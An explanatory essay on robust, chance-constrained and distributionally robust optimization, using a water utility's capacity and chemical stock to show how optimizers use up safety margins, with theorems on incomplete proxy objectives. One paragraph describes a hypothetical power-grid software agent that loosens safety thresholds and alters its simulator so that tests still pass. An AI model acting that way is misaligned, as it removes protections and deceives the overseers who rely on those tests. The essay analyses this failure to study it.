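# Do robust and distributionally robust optimization protect against unmodeled contingencies?

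## Why optimizers use up margins, and what a model can leave out

Mathematical optimization means choosing a plan by calculation. A planner specifies the quantities they control (the variables), a number to maximize or minimize (the objective), and the conditions a plan must meet (the constraints). A computer then searches for the best plan that meets those conditions. Airlines use it to schedule crews, and grid operators use it to decide which power stations to run.

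Systems that people run by experience usually have some margin between where they operate and the limit at which they fail, such as a spare pump, a full storeroom, or half an hour between connecting flights. Margins cost money and bring no return on an ordinary day. According to the margin-consumption argument, an optimizer reduces every costly margin to the lowest permitted level unless its objective or constraints protect that margin. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) made this argument briefly in *Of myths and moonshine*, writing that when the objective depends on only some of the variables, the system will often set the rest "to extreme values", and that one of those variables may be something people care about.

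Three families of methods are meant to restore margins. Robust optimization requires a plan to work for every value in a stated range, called the uncertainty set. Chance constraints require the plan to work with at least a stated probability. Distributionally robust optimization requires the plan to work for every probability distribution in a stated collection. Whether these methods restore the margins that matter depends on why the margins disappeared and what the model left out.

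### A water utility and its cheapest plan

A hypothetical water utility buys pumping capacity $x$, which costs 1 per unit, and a stock of treatment chemical $s$, which costs 1 per day of stock. Ten districts each use 10 units, give or take 2, so total demand should be about 100 but could be anywhere from 80 to 120. The utility now has $x = 110$ and $s = 20$, which uses its whole budget of 130. The chemical arrives daily, so the utility doesn't use the stock on a normal day.

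An analyst who wants the cheapest plan, and who takes every demand at its best estimate, writes:

$$\min\; x + s \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \ge 100,\; s \ge 0.$$

The answer is $x = 100$, $s = 0$, at a cost of 100. This is the nominal solution, the plan that is optimal if all data equal their best estimates. It saves 30, of which 10 comes from cutting spare capacity and 20 from cutting the chemical store. If total demand is as likely to be above its estimate as below it, the new plan falls short of demand about half the time. It also fails on the first day without a delivery.

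The analyst's problem is a linear program, meaning that the objective and all the constraints are linear. The acceptable plans therefore form a flat-sided region. If the variables cannot go below zero and a best plan exists, at least one best plan is at a corner of that region. This is because, if a best plan is not at a corner, one can move a short distance either way along some straight line and stay inside the region. The objective must be constant along that line, since if it got worse in one direction, it would get better in the other, and no plan can be better than a best plan. One can therefore follow the line to another constraint without changing the objective value, and repeating this step eventually leads to a corner. With $n$ variables, at least $n$ constraints are tight at a corner, meaning that they hold with exact equality. The utility has two variables, and both of its constraints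 are tight.

Tight corners do not fully prove that optimizers use up margins, because some constraints can have slack at a corner. If fire regulations required 115 units of capacity, for example, the demand constraint would have 15 units of slack. A more general argument does not need linearity. Suppose a plan holds more of a costly reserve than any constraint requires, and the excess has no value in the objective. A plan with slightly less of the reserve would still be acceptable and would cost less, so the original plan was not optimal. The margins that survive are those that cost nothing, those that a constraint requires, and those that come with something else the plan needs.

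### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about this exchange for objectives that omit something. A state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_L)$, and a person's utility $U(a)$ is continuous and strictly increasing in each one. The attributes share a resource constraint $C(a) \le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, so having more of anything uses up resources. Each attribute $i$ has a lower bound $b_i$. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and is strictly increasing in each of those. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

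In the utility example, let the two attributes be pumping capacity $x$ and chemical stock $s$, with the resource constraint $x + s \le 130$, and let the proxy be capacity alone. The machine then spends the whole budget on pumps, so $x = 130$ and $s = 0$. The analyst's plan also left the chemical store empty, though it minimized cost instead of maximizing capacity.

Their Theorem 1 says that if the process settles at some state $a^*$, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. The proof runs by contradiction:

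1. Suppose some unmentioned attribute $k$ ends above its bound, so that $a^*_k > b_k$.
2. Lower it by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Because $C$ rises strictly in every attribute, this frees some of the resource.
3. Spend what is freed on a mentioned attribute $j$, raising it by some small $\delta > 0$. Because $C$ is continuous, a small enough $\delta$ keeps the state feasible.
4. The proxy does not depend on $k$ and rises with $j$, so it is now strictly higher than at $a^*$. But the process was supposed to end at the proxy's highest feasible value. Hence $a^*_k = b_k$.

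The theorem does not say that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves remark that the result "may not even be suboptimal", and the utility shows how that can be. Suppose that at most one interruption of deliveries happens in a planning period, and that each day without treatment does damage worth $H$. The $d$-th day of stock then prevents damage only if the interruption lasts at least $d$ days, so it is worth its cost of 1 when

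$$H \cdot \Pr(\text{interruption lasts at least } d \text{ days}) > 1.$$

With $H = 1000$ and a 1-in-500 chance of a 20-day interruption, the twentieth day of stock saves 2 on average and is worth holding. If the chance is 1 in 2000, it saves 0.5 and the utility should not hold it. Some margins are therefore wasteful, and an optimizer that removes one may be correcting a manager's excessive caution. Theorem 1 alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which removing the reserve is dangerous.

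Theorem 2 gives further conditions under which harm is certain. For every utility level $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any given $u$, if the lower bound on at least one unmentioned attribute is low enough, complete optimization of any incomplete proxy brings utility down to $u$ or below. The proof reuses the exchange. Among the feasible states with utility of at least $u$, compactness guarantees one with the highest proxy value. Shifting a little from $k$ to $j$ in that state raises the proxy, so the new state must lie outside the set, where utility is below $u$. The lower bound matters because the exchange is possible only if $k$ can still be reduced. The compactness condition is typically satisfied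 through diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute adds less utility per unit of resource, until the trade is no longer worthwhile.

One of their examples is a content-recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. For every pair of attributes they used as the proxy, true utility eventually fell below its starting level. When the pair was revenue and engagement quality, true utility rose first, so early results would have looked like success.

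Theorem 2 applies only partly to physical reserves. A chemical store's stock cannot fall below zero, so the loss can be no larger than the loss from an empty store. For a utility with $H = 1000$ and frequent strikes at its supplier, that loss is still large enough to matter.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider forbidding the machine to change any attribute that the proxy leaves out. If the proxy matches true utility when those attributes are held fixed, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. If the stock is frozen at 20, the utility's cheapest plan becomes $x = 100$, $s = 20$, which costs 120. This plan saves 10 instead of 30 but keeps the stock. They concede that such a rule is difficult to apply to a large and unknown set of attributes.

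### Two later results

One objection to the model is that a proxy can depend on everything people value and still be too simple. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that reward every attribute people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. On the frontier of feasible states, no attribute can rise without another falling. The paper shows that if people value at least one state on this frontier at $\eta$ or less, some proxy of this kind leads a strong enough optimizer to an outcome worth no more than $\eta$. In its restaurant example, an objective that rises with both meals served and customer satisfaction still peaks where no customer is satisfied. The result proves that such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say it does not show that they are likely.

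The same thing happens to the utility with a single wrong number. Suppose the analyst credits each day of stock with a value $w$, so that the objective becomes $x + (1 - w)s$. The best stock is then zero if $w$ is 0.9 and as much as the storeroom holds if $w$ is 1.1. Because the objective is linear, it generally pushes the stock to one of these extremes, so a modest error in the credit can eliminate the whole margin. Including a margin in the objective therefore protects it less than it might seem to.

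Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much a designer would have to specify for a fixed objective to be safe in the hands of a very capable optimizer. They measure this in bits of information about the designer's true preferences $r^*$ contained in the proxy $\hat r$, and derive a lower bound:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

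Here $V^\dagger$ is the lowest acceptable level of performance, and $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of true performance when the optimizer pursues an objective that carries no information about what people want. The $d_{\text{KL}}$ term measures how far apart the two performance levels are, and grows as safe outcomes become rarer. $p_{\text{att}}$ is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. Since a given safe outcome will usually be out of reach, the designer needs a long list of alternatives, and $1/p_{\text{att}}$ is roughly the length of that list. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a software agent, each entry might take up terabytes and the list might have millions or billions of entries.

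Those magnitudes depend heavily on the inputs. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.001$ and $p_{\text{att}}$ at one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a manageable size. The bound reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among all possible outcomes.

Their informal example bears more directly on margins than the theorem does. A software agent manages code for a power grid and is scored on how few outages occur and how many simulation tests pass. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The distance between the old thresholds and the point of real damage was a margin, and keeping it only lowered the agent's score. The designer could patch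 this failure once somebody noticed it, but there are, on their account, too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

This strengthens the argument that optimizers use up margins, because it rules out the reply that a careful planner will write down every margin worth keeping. But the theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. An extension lets outcomes within a known cluster share one value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the list would stay about as long. Engineering hazards seem more closely linked than that, since a strike, a factory fire and a flooded road all stop the same delivery. The results also cover only objectives that score outcomes, not actions. A further theorem shows that, under mild conditions, a suitably weakened optimizer can improve on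 the starting point even with a very crude proxy, so how much margin an optimizer uses up depends on how hard it optimizes.

### Three kinds of omission

An unmodeled contingency is an event that the model leaves out. The phrase covers at least three situations, all of which can happen to the utility.

Demand may go beyond the range the model considers. Suppose the utility has become cautious and bought $x = 120$, enough for every district to use 12 units at once. In a heat wave each district uses 14, a value the model left out, so total demand is 140 and the pumps fall 20 short.

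A probability may be wrong. Suppose the utility holds $x = 110$ because its analyst puts the chance of demand above 110 at 1 in 100, but the true chance is 1 in 10. The utility then runs short ten times as often as it meant to, even though the analyst had considered every level of demand that occurs.

The supplier may also fail, but the model doesn't represent deliveries. Stock appears only in the cost and in its own lower bound. Widening the range of demand to 200, or giving high demand any probability, may raise the best $x$, but the best $s$ stays at zero because no level of demand makes a day of stock useful.

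Two people can disagree about whether robust methods handle unmodeled contingencies because one is thinking of the heat wave and the other of the supplier. Which kind of error a contingency represents also depends on the model. If the analyst adds a variable for daily deliveries and fixes it at "always arrives", a supplier failure becomes a value outside the range considered, the same sort of error as the heat wave, but someone has to think of deliveries before the variable can be added.

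Some margins protect against hazards that nobody thought of. Spare pumping capacity is a shared margin, a reserve that helps against several hazards, such as high demand, a broken pump or a leaking main. If the utility buys $x = 120$ out of caution about demand and a 15-unit pump breaks on an ordinary day, the remaining 105 units still cover the 100 that the districts need, even though the model contained no breakdowns. (If the pump breaks during a heat wave, the same spare units cannot cover both the lost capacity and the extra demand.) The chemical stock is a dedicated margin, which helps only when deliveries are lost, so more caution about demand would not lead the utility to buy it.

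The conditions attached to a robust method's guarantees show which omissions it might not protect against. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, applied the robust approach to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns behavior from a numerical reward. They assume that the stated reward has a known, imperfect correlation with the true reward in the situations that an existing reference policy visits. They look for the behavior that does best under the worst reward function consistent with that correlation. This behavior is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy if the true reward is among the functions they considered and the behavior stays within situations that the reference policy visits. Outside those situations, the correlation doesn't limit the reward, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

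The water utility's analyst might not have allowed for a district that uses 14 units, might have mistaken a 1-in-10 chance for 1 in 100, or might have left a supplier out of the model. The corresponding question is which of these omissions a robust method can cover.

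## How robust optimization and chance constraints reserve a margin, and what it costs

The water utility's cheapest plan only has to meet the best estimate of demand, but a robust plan has to meet every demand in the uncertainty set. Even the cheapest robust plan therefore includes a reserve, which an optimizer can't cut without breaking a constraint. The size of the reserve depends on the size and shape of the set.

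### One constraint and three uncertainty sets

A planner chooses the $x_j$ in a linear constraint, $\sum_j a_j x_j \le b$, but knows the coefficients $a_j$ only roughly. Each coefficient $a_j$ equals $\bar a_j + \hat a_j z_j$, where $\bar a_j$ is the best estimate, $\hat a_j$ is the largest deviation the planner expects, and $z_j$ is the coefficient's position within the expected range, from $-1$ at the bottom to $1$ at the top.

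A robust plan must satisfy the constraint for every combination $z$ in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{Z}$. There are usually infinitely many combinations, but a plan that satisfies the constraint in the worst case satisfies it in all of them. The robust counterpart of the constraint is therefore

$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j \;+\; \max_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \sum_j \hat a_j x_j z_j \;\le\; b.$$

The second term is the reserve. For the utility, the uncertain quantities are the ten districts' demands, $10 + 2z_j$, and their sum must not exceed capacity. The robust counterpart is

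$$x \;\ge\; 100 + 2\max_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \sum_{j=1}^{10} z_j.$$

The oldest of the three sets is the box, which allows every coefficient to take its worst value at the same time. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) dates the first published study of this kind to A. L. Soyster's work in 1973. The reserve is $\sum_j \hat a_j |x_j|$, the sum of all the largest deviations. For the utility, every $z_j$ equals 1, so every district uses 12 units and capacity must be 120.

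Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, called this approach extremely conservative because in practice coefficients seldom all reach their worst values at once. They preferred ellipsoidal uncertainty sets. The simplest such set contains every $z$ with $\sqrt{\sum_j z_j^2} \le \Omega$, so one coefficient can deviate a long way or many can deviate a little. The worst case over this set requires a reserve of $\Omega\sqrt{\sum_j \hat a_j^2 x_j^2}$. With $\Omega = 2$, the utility needs $100 + 2 \cdot 2\sqrt{10}$, or about 112.6 units. In the worst case, every district now uses about 11.3 units.

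*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001) uses a budget set, in which at most $\Gamma$ coefficients deviate fully. If $\Gamma$ is not a whole number, one more coefficient deviates by the remaining fraction. For whole $\Gamma$, the reserve is the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest values of $\hat a_j |x_j|$. With $\Gamma = 3$, the utility must be ready for any three districts to use 12 units while the rest use 10, so it needs a capacity of 106. Those 6 spare units also cover a day on which all ten districts use 10.6. Setting $\Gamma = 0$ gives the nominal plan, and $\Gamma = 10$ gives the box.

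In each case the optimizer buys exactly the capacity needed for the worst case in the set. It still reduces the margin to the lowest permitted level, as in the margin-consumption argument, but that level is higher. The chemical stock remains at zero under all three sets.

### Why the budget version stays linear

The budget set seems to create one constraint for every choice of $\Gamma$ coefficients. Ten districts with $\Gamma = 3$ give 120 choices, but 200 coefficients with $\Gamma = 34$ give more than $10^{38}$. Bertsimas and Sim avoided listing the constraints by using duality, the fact that a linear program that maximizes has a companion that minimizes, with the same optimal value.

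Write $c_j = \hat a_j |x_j|$ for the most that coefficient $j$ can add. For a fixed plan, the reserve is the optimal value of a small linear program:

$$\max_z \sum_j c_j z_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j z_j \le \Gamma,\;\; 0 \le z_j \le 1.$$

Its dual has one variable $\lambda$ for the budget and one variable $p_j$ for each upper limit on $z_j$:

$$\min_{\lambda,\,p}\; \Gamma\lambda + \sum_j p_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lambda + p_j \ge c_j,\;\; \lambda \ge 0,\; p_j \ge 0.$$

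For any permitted $z$ and any permitted $\lambda$ and $p$,

$$\sum_j c_j z_j \;\le\; \sum_j (\lambda + p_j) z_j \;\le\; \Gamma\lambda + \sum_j p_j.$$

Every permitted pair $(\lambda, p)$ therefore gives an amount at least as large as the reserve needed, and duality guarantees that the best pair gives exactly that amount. The planner doesn't have to carry out the inner minimization separately. It is enough that some pair satisfies

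$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j + \Gamma\lambda + \sum_j p_j \le b,$$

so the optimizer can choose $\lambda$ and the $p_j$ along with the plan. The absolute value in $c_j$ is also easy to remove, by adding a variable $y_j$ with $-y_j \le x_j \le y_j$ and using $\hat a_j y_j$ in its place. All the resulting constraints are linear. For the utility every $c_j$ is 2, so $\lambda = 2$ and $p_j = 0$ give a reserve of $3 \cdot 2 = 6$, as before.

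Gorissen and colleagues set out the same steps for any flat-sided uncertainty set: they write the worst case as a maximization, replace it with its dual, and drop the dual's minimization. An ellipsoid has a curved surface, so its counterpart contains a square root. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed that the resulting conic quadratic program takes about as much computation as a linear program of similar size. Linearity matters more when some variables must be whole numbers, such as a 0 or 1 for whether to build a pumping station. Bertsimas and Sim's counterpart stays linear, so the software that solves the nominal version of such a problem can also solve the robust one.

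### Probability bounds, and a heat wave

If more than $\Gamma$ coefficients deviate fully, the plan may still hold, because other coefficients may be below their estimates. Bertsimas and Sim bounded the probability that it fails. Their simplest bound, for $n$ uncertain coefficients, is $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$. The derivation is short when all the deviations have the same size, as they do for the utility. For any $\theta > 0$,

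$$\Pr\Big(\sum_j z_j \ge \Gamma\Big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta \sum_j z_j}\big]}{e^{\theta\Gamma}} \;=\; \frac{\prod_j \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta z_j}\big]}{e^{\theta\Gamma}} \;\le\; e^{\,n\theta^2/2 - \theta\Gamma}.$$

The first step uses Markov's inequality. The second splits the expectation of a product into a product of expectations, which requires the deviations to be independent. The third uses the assumption that each deviation lies between $-1$ and $1$ and is symmetric, meaning that the true value is as likely to be above the estimate by any given amount as below it. Choosing $\theta = \Gamma/n$ gives the bound.

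For a 1 percent chance of failure with $n = 10$, this bound requires $\Gamma = 9.6$, which is nearly the full box. A sharper bound in the same paper, built from binomial probabilities, requires only 8.2. Bertsimas and Sim also give a normal approximation to the sharper bound. If $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable probability of failure and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then

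$$\Gamma \approx 1 + \Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{n}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $n = 10$, this is $1 + 2.33 \times 3.16$, or about 8.4, so the utility needs a capacity of 116.7. With only five independent districts, it would have to cover the full box, because all five could be at the top of their ranges with probability 1/32, which is more than 1 percent.

The budget reduces the margin more as the number of coefficients grows. With 2,000 coefficients, $\Gamma = 105$ is enough to keep the probability of violating the constraint to 1 percent. A utility with 2,000 such districts and an expected demand of 20,000 would need 210 spare units, or about 1 percent of demand, compared with 16.7 percent for the utility with ten districts. Low demand in some districts offsets high demand in others, and does so more reliably when there are more districts.

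A heat wave removes this effect because it raises demand in all the districts together, even if each district stays within its range. If all ten districts reach 12 at once, total demand is 120, which exceeds a capacity of 116.7. The table compares the plans when the districts vary independently and when they move together. In both cases, each district's demand taken alone is equally likely to be anywhere between 8 and 12.

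| Plan | Capacity | Chance of shortage, districts independent | Chance of shortage, districts move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, $\Gamma = 3$ | 106 | 5% | 35% |
| Ellipsoid, radius 2 | 112.6 | 0.01% | 18% |
| Budget, $\Gamma = 8.4$ | 116.7 | less than 0.0001% | 8% |
| Box | 120 | 0 | 0 |

The third plan fails much less than 1 percent of the time when the districts' demands are independent, because the bound also has to hold for less favorable symmetric distributions. When the demands rise and fall together, the plan fails eight times as often as the bound permits. The utility with 2,000 districts is even more exposed, since a heat wave that raised every district's demand by just 2 percent would require more than its entire reserve.

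An analyst who knows about dependence can include it in the model. Bertsimas and Sim describe a version in which a few independent sources of uncertainty each affect many coefficients, and the budget limits how many sources reach their worst values. Suppose weather can move every district by up to 1 unit in the same direction, and each district also varies by up to 1 unit on its own. There are then 11 sources, and weather is the largest because it can add 10 units to the total. Keeping the chance of shortage below 1 percent requires $\Gamma \approx 8.7$ and a capacity of about 117.7, even though each district's range is the same as before. If weather were the only source, any $\Gamma$ of 1 or more would give the box.

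The guarantee is much weaker if the analyst doesn't know how the deviations depend on one another. *Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet, 2021) derives one formula that covers the common uncertainty sets and calls independence an "admittedly strong assumption". Without it, the paper's bound for the budget set weakens from $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$ to $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n^2)}$. For the plan with a capacity of 116.7, the weaker bound is about 70 percent, which is too high to be useful. To get a stronger guarantee, the utility would have to know something about the dependence or buy close to the full 120.

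A robust plan therefore comes with two guarantees. The first is that it works for every value in the set, however likely those values are and however they depend on one another. The second is that it probably works for values outside the set, which depends on the errors offsetting each other. In an investment example from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, each share's return is at either the top or the bottom of its range, with equal probability. With an ellipsoid of radius 6, the portfolio has a less than 1 in 10 million chance of falling below its guaranteed return. But if there are more than 36 shares, the ellipsoid contains none of the return vectors that can actually occur, so all of the protection comes from the second guarantee, which relies on the returns being independent and symmetric.

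### The price of robustness

The price of robustness is the objective value lost, at the nominal data, by choosing the robust plan over the nominal one. For the utility, whose nominal plan costs 100, the price is 20 for the box, 12.6 for the ellipsoid, 6 for $\Gamma = 3$ and 16.7 for $\Gamma = 8.4$. The price leaves out what the reserve saves when demand is high, so a large price doesn't by itself make a plan bad.

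Bertsimas and Sim measured how much value a robust solution loses in a knapsack problem, in which a planner chooses the most valuable load that stays within a weight limit. They generated 200 items with nominal weights between 20 and 29 and set the limit at 4,000. Each true weight could differ from its nominal value by up to 10 percent, independently and symmetrically. They solved the problem for a range of uncertainty budgets.

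| $\Gamma$ | Bound on the chance of exceeding the limit | Value of the load | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nominal) | no protection | 5,592 | 0 |
| 2.8 | 45% | 5,585 | 0.13% |
| 14.1 | 18% | 5,557 | 0.63% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 59.4 | 0.002% | 5,456 | 2.43% |
| 116.0 | $2 \times 10^{-16}$ | 5,342 | 4.47% |
| Box | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Protection reduced the value only a little here, for two reasons. First, the optimizer drops the items worth least for their weight, so full protection lowered the value by only 5.5 percent, even though it is equivalent to cutting the weight limit by 9 percent. Second, the errors of the many items offset each other, so a loss of about 1.5 percent was enough to bring the chance of overloading below 1 percent.

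The second reason fails if all the weights are wrong in the same direction. At $\Gamma = 36.8$ the load has a reserve of at most 107 units. If every item weighed 4 percent more than its labeled weight, the load would exceed the limit, although each item would be well within its 10 percent range. In this experiment, most of the difference between a 1.5 percent loss in value and a 5.5 percent loss comes from assuming that such a shared error doesn't happen.

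Protection worsened the objective more on PILOT4, a problem from a standard library of linear programs. Bertsimas and Sim let the coefficients that looked unnecessarily precise vary by up to 2 percent. Full protection made the objective 7.1 percent worse, and reducing the protection helped little. The objective was still 3.7 percent worse under a plan whose bound allowed a constraint to fail half the time. No constraint in PILOT4 has more than 29 uncertain coefficients, so their errors offset each other less, and lowering the budget helps less.

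Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's investment example has 150 shares, and those with higher expected returns are also riskier. The nominal plan puts all the money in the share with the highest expected return. It earns 20 percent on average but loses 9 percent of the capital half the time. The robust plan, with an ellipsoid of radius 1.5, divides the money equally among all the shares. Its average return was 18 percent, and it never earned less than 11 percent in 3,600 simulated years. The simulations drew the returns independently, as the plan's guarantee assumes. If all 150 shares had fallen to the bottom of their ranges together, the robust plan would have lost about 2 percent, which is still less than the nominal plan's 9 percent loss.

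Some of the performance lost to robustness may also be avoidable. Several plans can be equally good in the worst case but differ under ordinary conditions, and a solver that optimizes only the worst case may return an inferior one. Gorissen and colleagues describe a remedy from Iancu and Trichakis, who solve a second problem to improve the result at the nominal data without worsening the worst case.

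A larger saving is possible when some decisions can wait. Basic robust optimization fixes every decision before the data are known, which can make a problem look harder than it is. In one of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's examples, every possible version of the data has a solution that costs 1, but no single plan is acceptable for all of them. Adjustable robust optimization lets later decisions depend on what has happened by then. Planners usually restrict those decisions to linear functions of the data to keep the calculation manageable. The utility could, for example, buy less permanent capacity and hire mobile pumps when the forecast is hot. Part of its margin is then the ability to respond, and the plan depends on mobile pumps being available when every nearby utility wants them.

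### Chance constraints

A box requires a largest possible demand, and the utility may not have one. If demand follows a normal distribution, any capacity has some chance of being too small. Chance constraints deal with this by fixing an acceptable probability of failure in advance. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, trace the idea to work by Charnes and Cooper in the 1950s. For the utility, with demand $D$ and an acceptable probability $\varepsilon$, the constraint is

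$$\Pr(D \le x) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

If $D$ is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 5, this becomes $x \ge 100 + 5\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$. A reliability of 99 percent requires a capacity of $100 + 5 \times 2.33$, or about 111.6. Like the ellipsoid's requirement, this is a mean plus a multiple of a measure of spread. Here the probability determines the multiple, whereas in the robust version the planner chose a radius and worked out a probability afterwards.

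The 99 percent holds only if the assumed distribution is correct. Suppose the analyst calculated the standard deviation of 5 by treating ten districts as independent, when the correlation between any two of them is really 0.3. The true standard deviation of the total is about 9.6, and a capacity of 111.6 falls short 11 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. The analyst can't detect this error from the constraint itself. Distributionally robust optimization is meant to cover errors of this kind.

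Chance constraints can also be hard to compute with. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) identify two difficulties in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*. Sometimes the only way to check a plan is to simulate it many times, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more simulations. The acceptable plans may also form a nonconvex set, meaning that a mixture of two acceptable plans can be unacceptable. For example, suppose one plan fails in a drought, another fails in a flood, and each event has a 1 percent probability. Both plans meet a 99 percent requirement, but a plan halfway between them might fail in both events and so miss the requirement. Standard methods for finding the best plan rely on convexity, so they can stop at a poor plan or fail to find one.

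### Conditional value-at-risk

Nemirovski and Shapiro's response is to replace the chance constraint with a stricter one that is convex. Let $Z$ be the amount by which demand exceeds capacity, so that a shortage means $Z > 0$. For any $t > 0$, the quantity $\max(1 + Z/t,\, 0)$ is at least 1 whenever there is a shortage and is never negative, so its average is at least the probability of a shortage:

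$$\Pr(Z > 0) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(1 + Z/t,\, 0)\big].$$

If some $t$ makes the right-hand side no larger than $\varepsilon$, the chance constraint holds. Multiplying by $t$, dividing by $\varepsilon$ and writing $\tau = -t$ turns this condition into

$$\min_\tau \Big\{ \tau + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z - \tau,\, 0)\big] \Big\} \;\le\; 0.$$

The left-hand side is the conditional value-at-risk of $Z$. For a continuous distribution, it equals the average of $Z$ over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. Nemirovski and Shapiro credit Rockafellar and Uryasev with the idea of using it in place of a chance constraint, and show that it is the tightest approximation of its type.

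With normal demand and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the constraint on conditional value-at-risk requires capacity equal to average demand on the worst 1 percent of days, which is about 113.3, or 1.7 units more than the chance constraint requires. In return, the planner gets a convex problem and a constraint that takes account of the size of failures, which the chance constraint does not limit. Suppose demand is 100 on 99.5 percent of days and 140 on the rest. A 99 percent chance constraint allows a capacity of 100, which leaves the utility 40 units short on the bad days, and it would allow the same capacity if demand on those days were 1,000. The constraint on conditional value-at-risk requires a capacity of 120 when demand on the bad days is 140, because half of the worst 1 percent of days have a demand of 140 and half have a demand of 100. It would require 550 if demand on the bad days were 1,000.

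A chance constraint limits the probability of failure but not its severity, so an optimizer won't make the permitted failures milder if doing so worsens the objective. Conditional value-at-risk partly addresses this by accounting for the average loss in the worst cases. That average still depends on the assumed distribution, so an event that the analyst gave zero probability contributes nothing to it, however severe the event is.

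### The scenario approach

A planner with records of past demand may prefer to use them directly through the scenario approach, which requires the plan to work for every one of $N$ independent samples of the uncertain data. The planner needs a way to sample from the distribution but doesn't need a formula for it. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, developed a theory of how many samples are enough, and Campi and Garatti later found a bound that cannot be improved in general.

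The bound involves two probabilities. The violation probability $V$ is the chance that the chosen plan fails on new data, and the planner wants it to be at most $\varepsilon$. But the plan depends on the samples, and an unlucky draw could produce a bad one. For a convex problem with $d$ decision variables, Campi and Garatti show that

$$\Pr(V > \varepsilon) \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

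When capacity is the only decision, $d = 1$ and the right-hand side is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The cheapest capacity that covers all the samples is the highest demand among them. That capacity falls short more than 1 percent of the time only if no sample came from the top 1 percent of demands, which has probability $0.99^N$. The utility therefore needs 459 samples to be 99 percent confident of 99 percent reliability.

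In one of their examples, Campi and Garatti fit the narrowest strip that contains 1,650 random points in a plane, using three decision variables for the strip's slope, height and width. With a confidence of about $1 - 10^{-5}$, the strip contains at least 99 percent of the distribution the points came from. An earlier bound gave a confidence below zero for the same problem, which guarantees nothing.

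The number of samples needed rises with the number of decisions. For 200 variables, with $\varepsilon$ at 1 percent and confidence at 99 percent, Nemirovski and Shapiro calculated from an older formula that a planner would need 285,063 samples. Campi and Garatti's bound reduces this to about 23,000, which is still a lot if each sample is a day of operation.

Rare events are a more serious obstacle than large problems. If the utility wants to fall short on at most 1 day in 10,000, even a problem with a single decision variable requires about 46,000 samples for 99 percent confidence, or 126 years of daily records. The planner could generate samples from a computer model instead, but as Bertsimas and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds for the distribution that the samples came from, which should be as close as possible to the true one.

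Daily records don't fully meet the conditions either. The 459 samples for 99 percent reliability would take about fifteen months to collect, and hot days come in runs, so many of the hot days in the record might come from only one or two separate spells. The record might also miss a change in the distribution caused by a new housing estate or a warmer decade. Collecting more demand data would capture more hot spells but wouldn't help with the chemical stock.

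## How distributionally robust optimization works, and which events it can include

The utility's capacity of 111.6 gives 99 percent reliability only if demand follows the distribution that the analyst assumed. Distributionally robust optimization replaces that single distribution with an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions that the planner considers possible. The planner then chooses the plan with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in the collection:

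$$\min_{x \in X}\; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x, Z)].$$

Here $x$ is the plan, $Z$ is the uncertain data, $\ell$ is the loss and $\mathcal{P}$ is the ambiguity set. The worst case can also go into a constraint. For the utility, with demand $D$, a 99 percent chance constraint becomes

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; P(D > x) \;\le\; 1\%.$$

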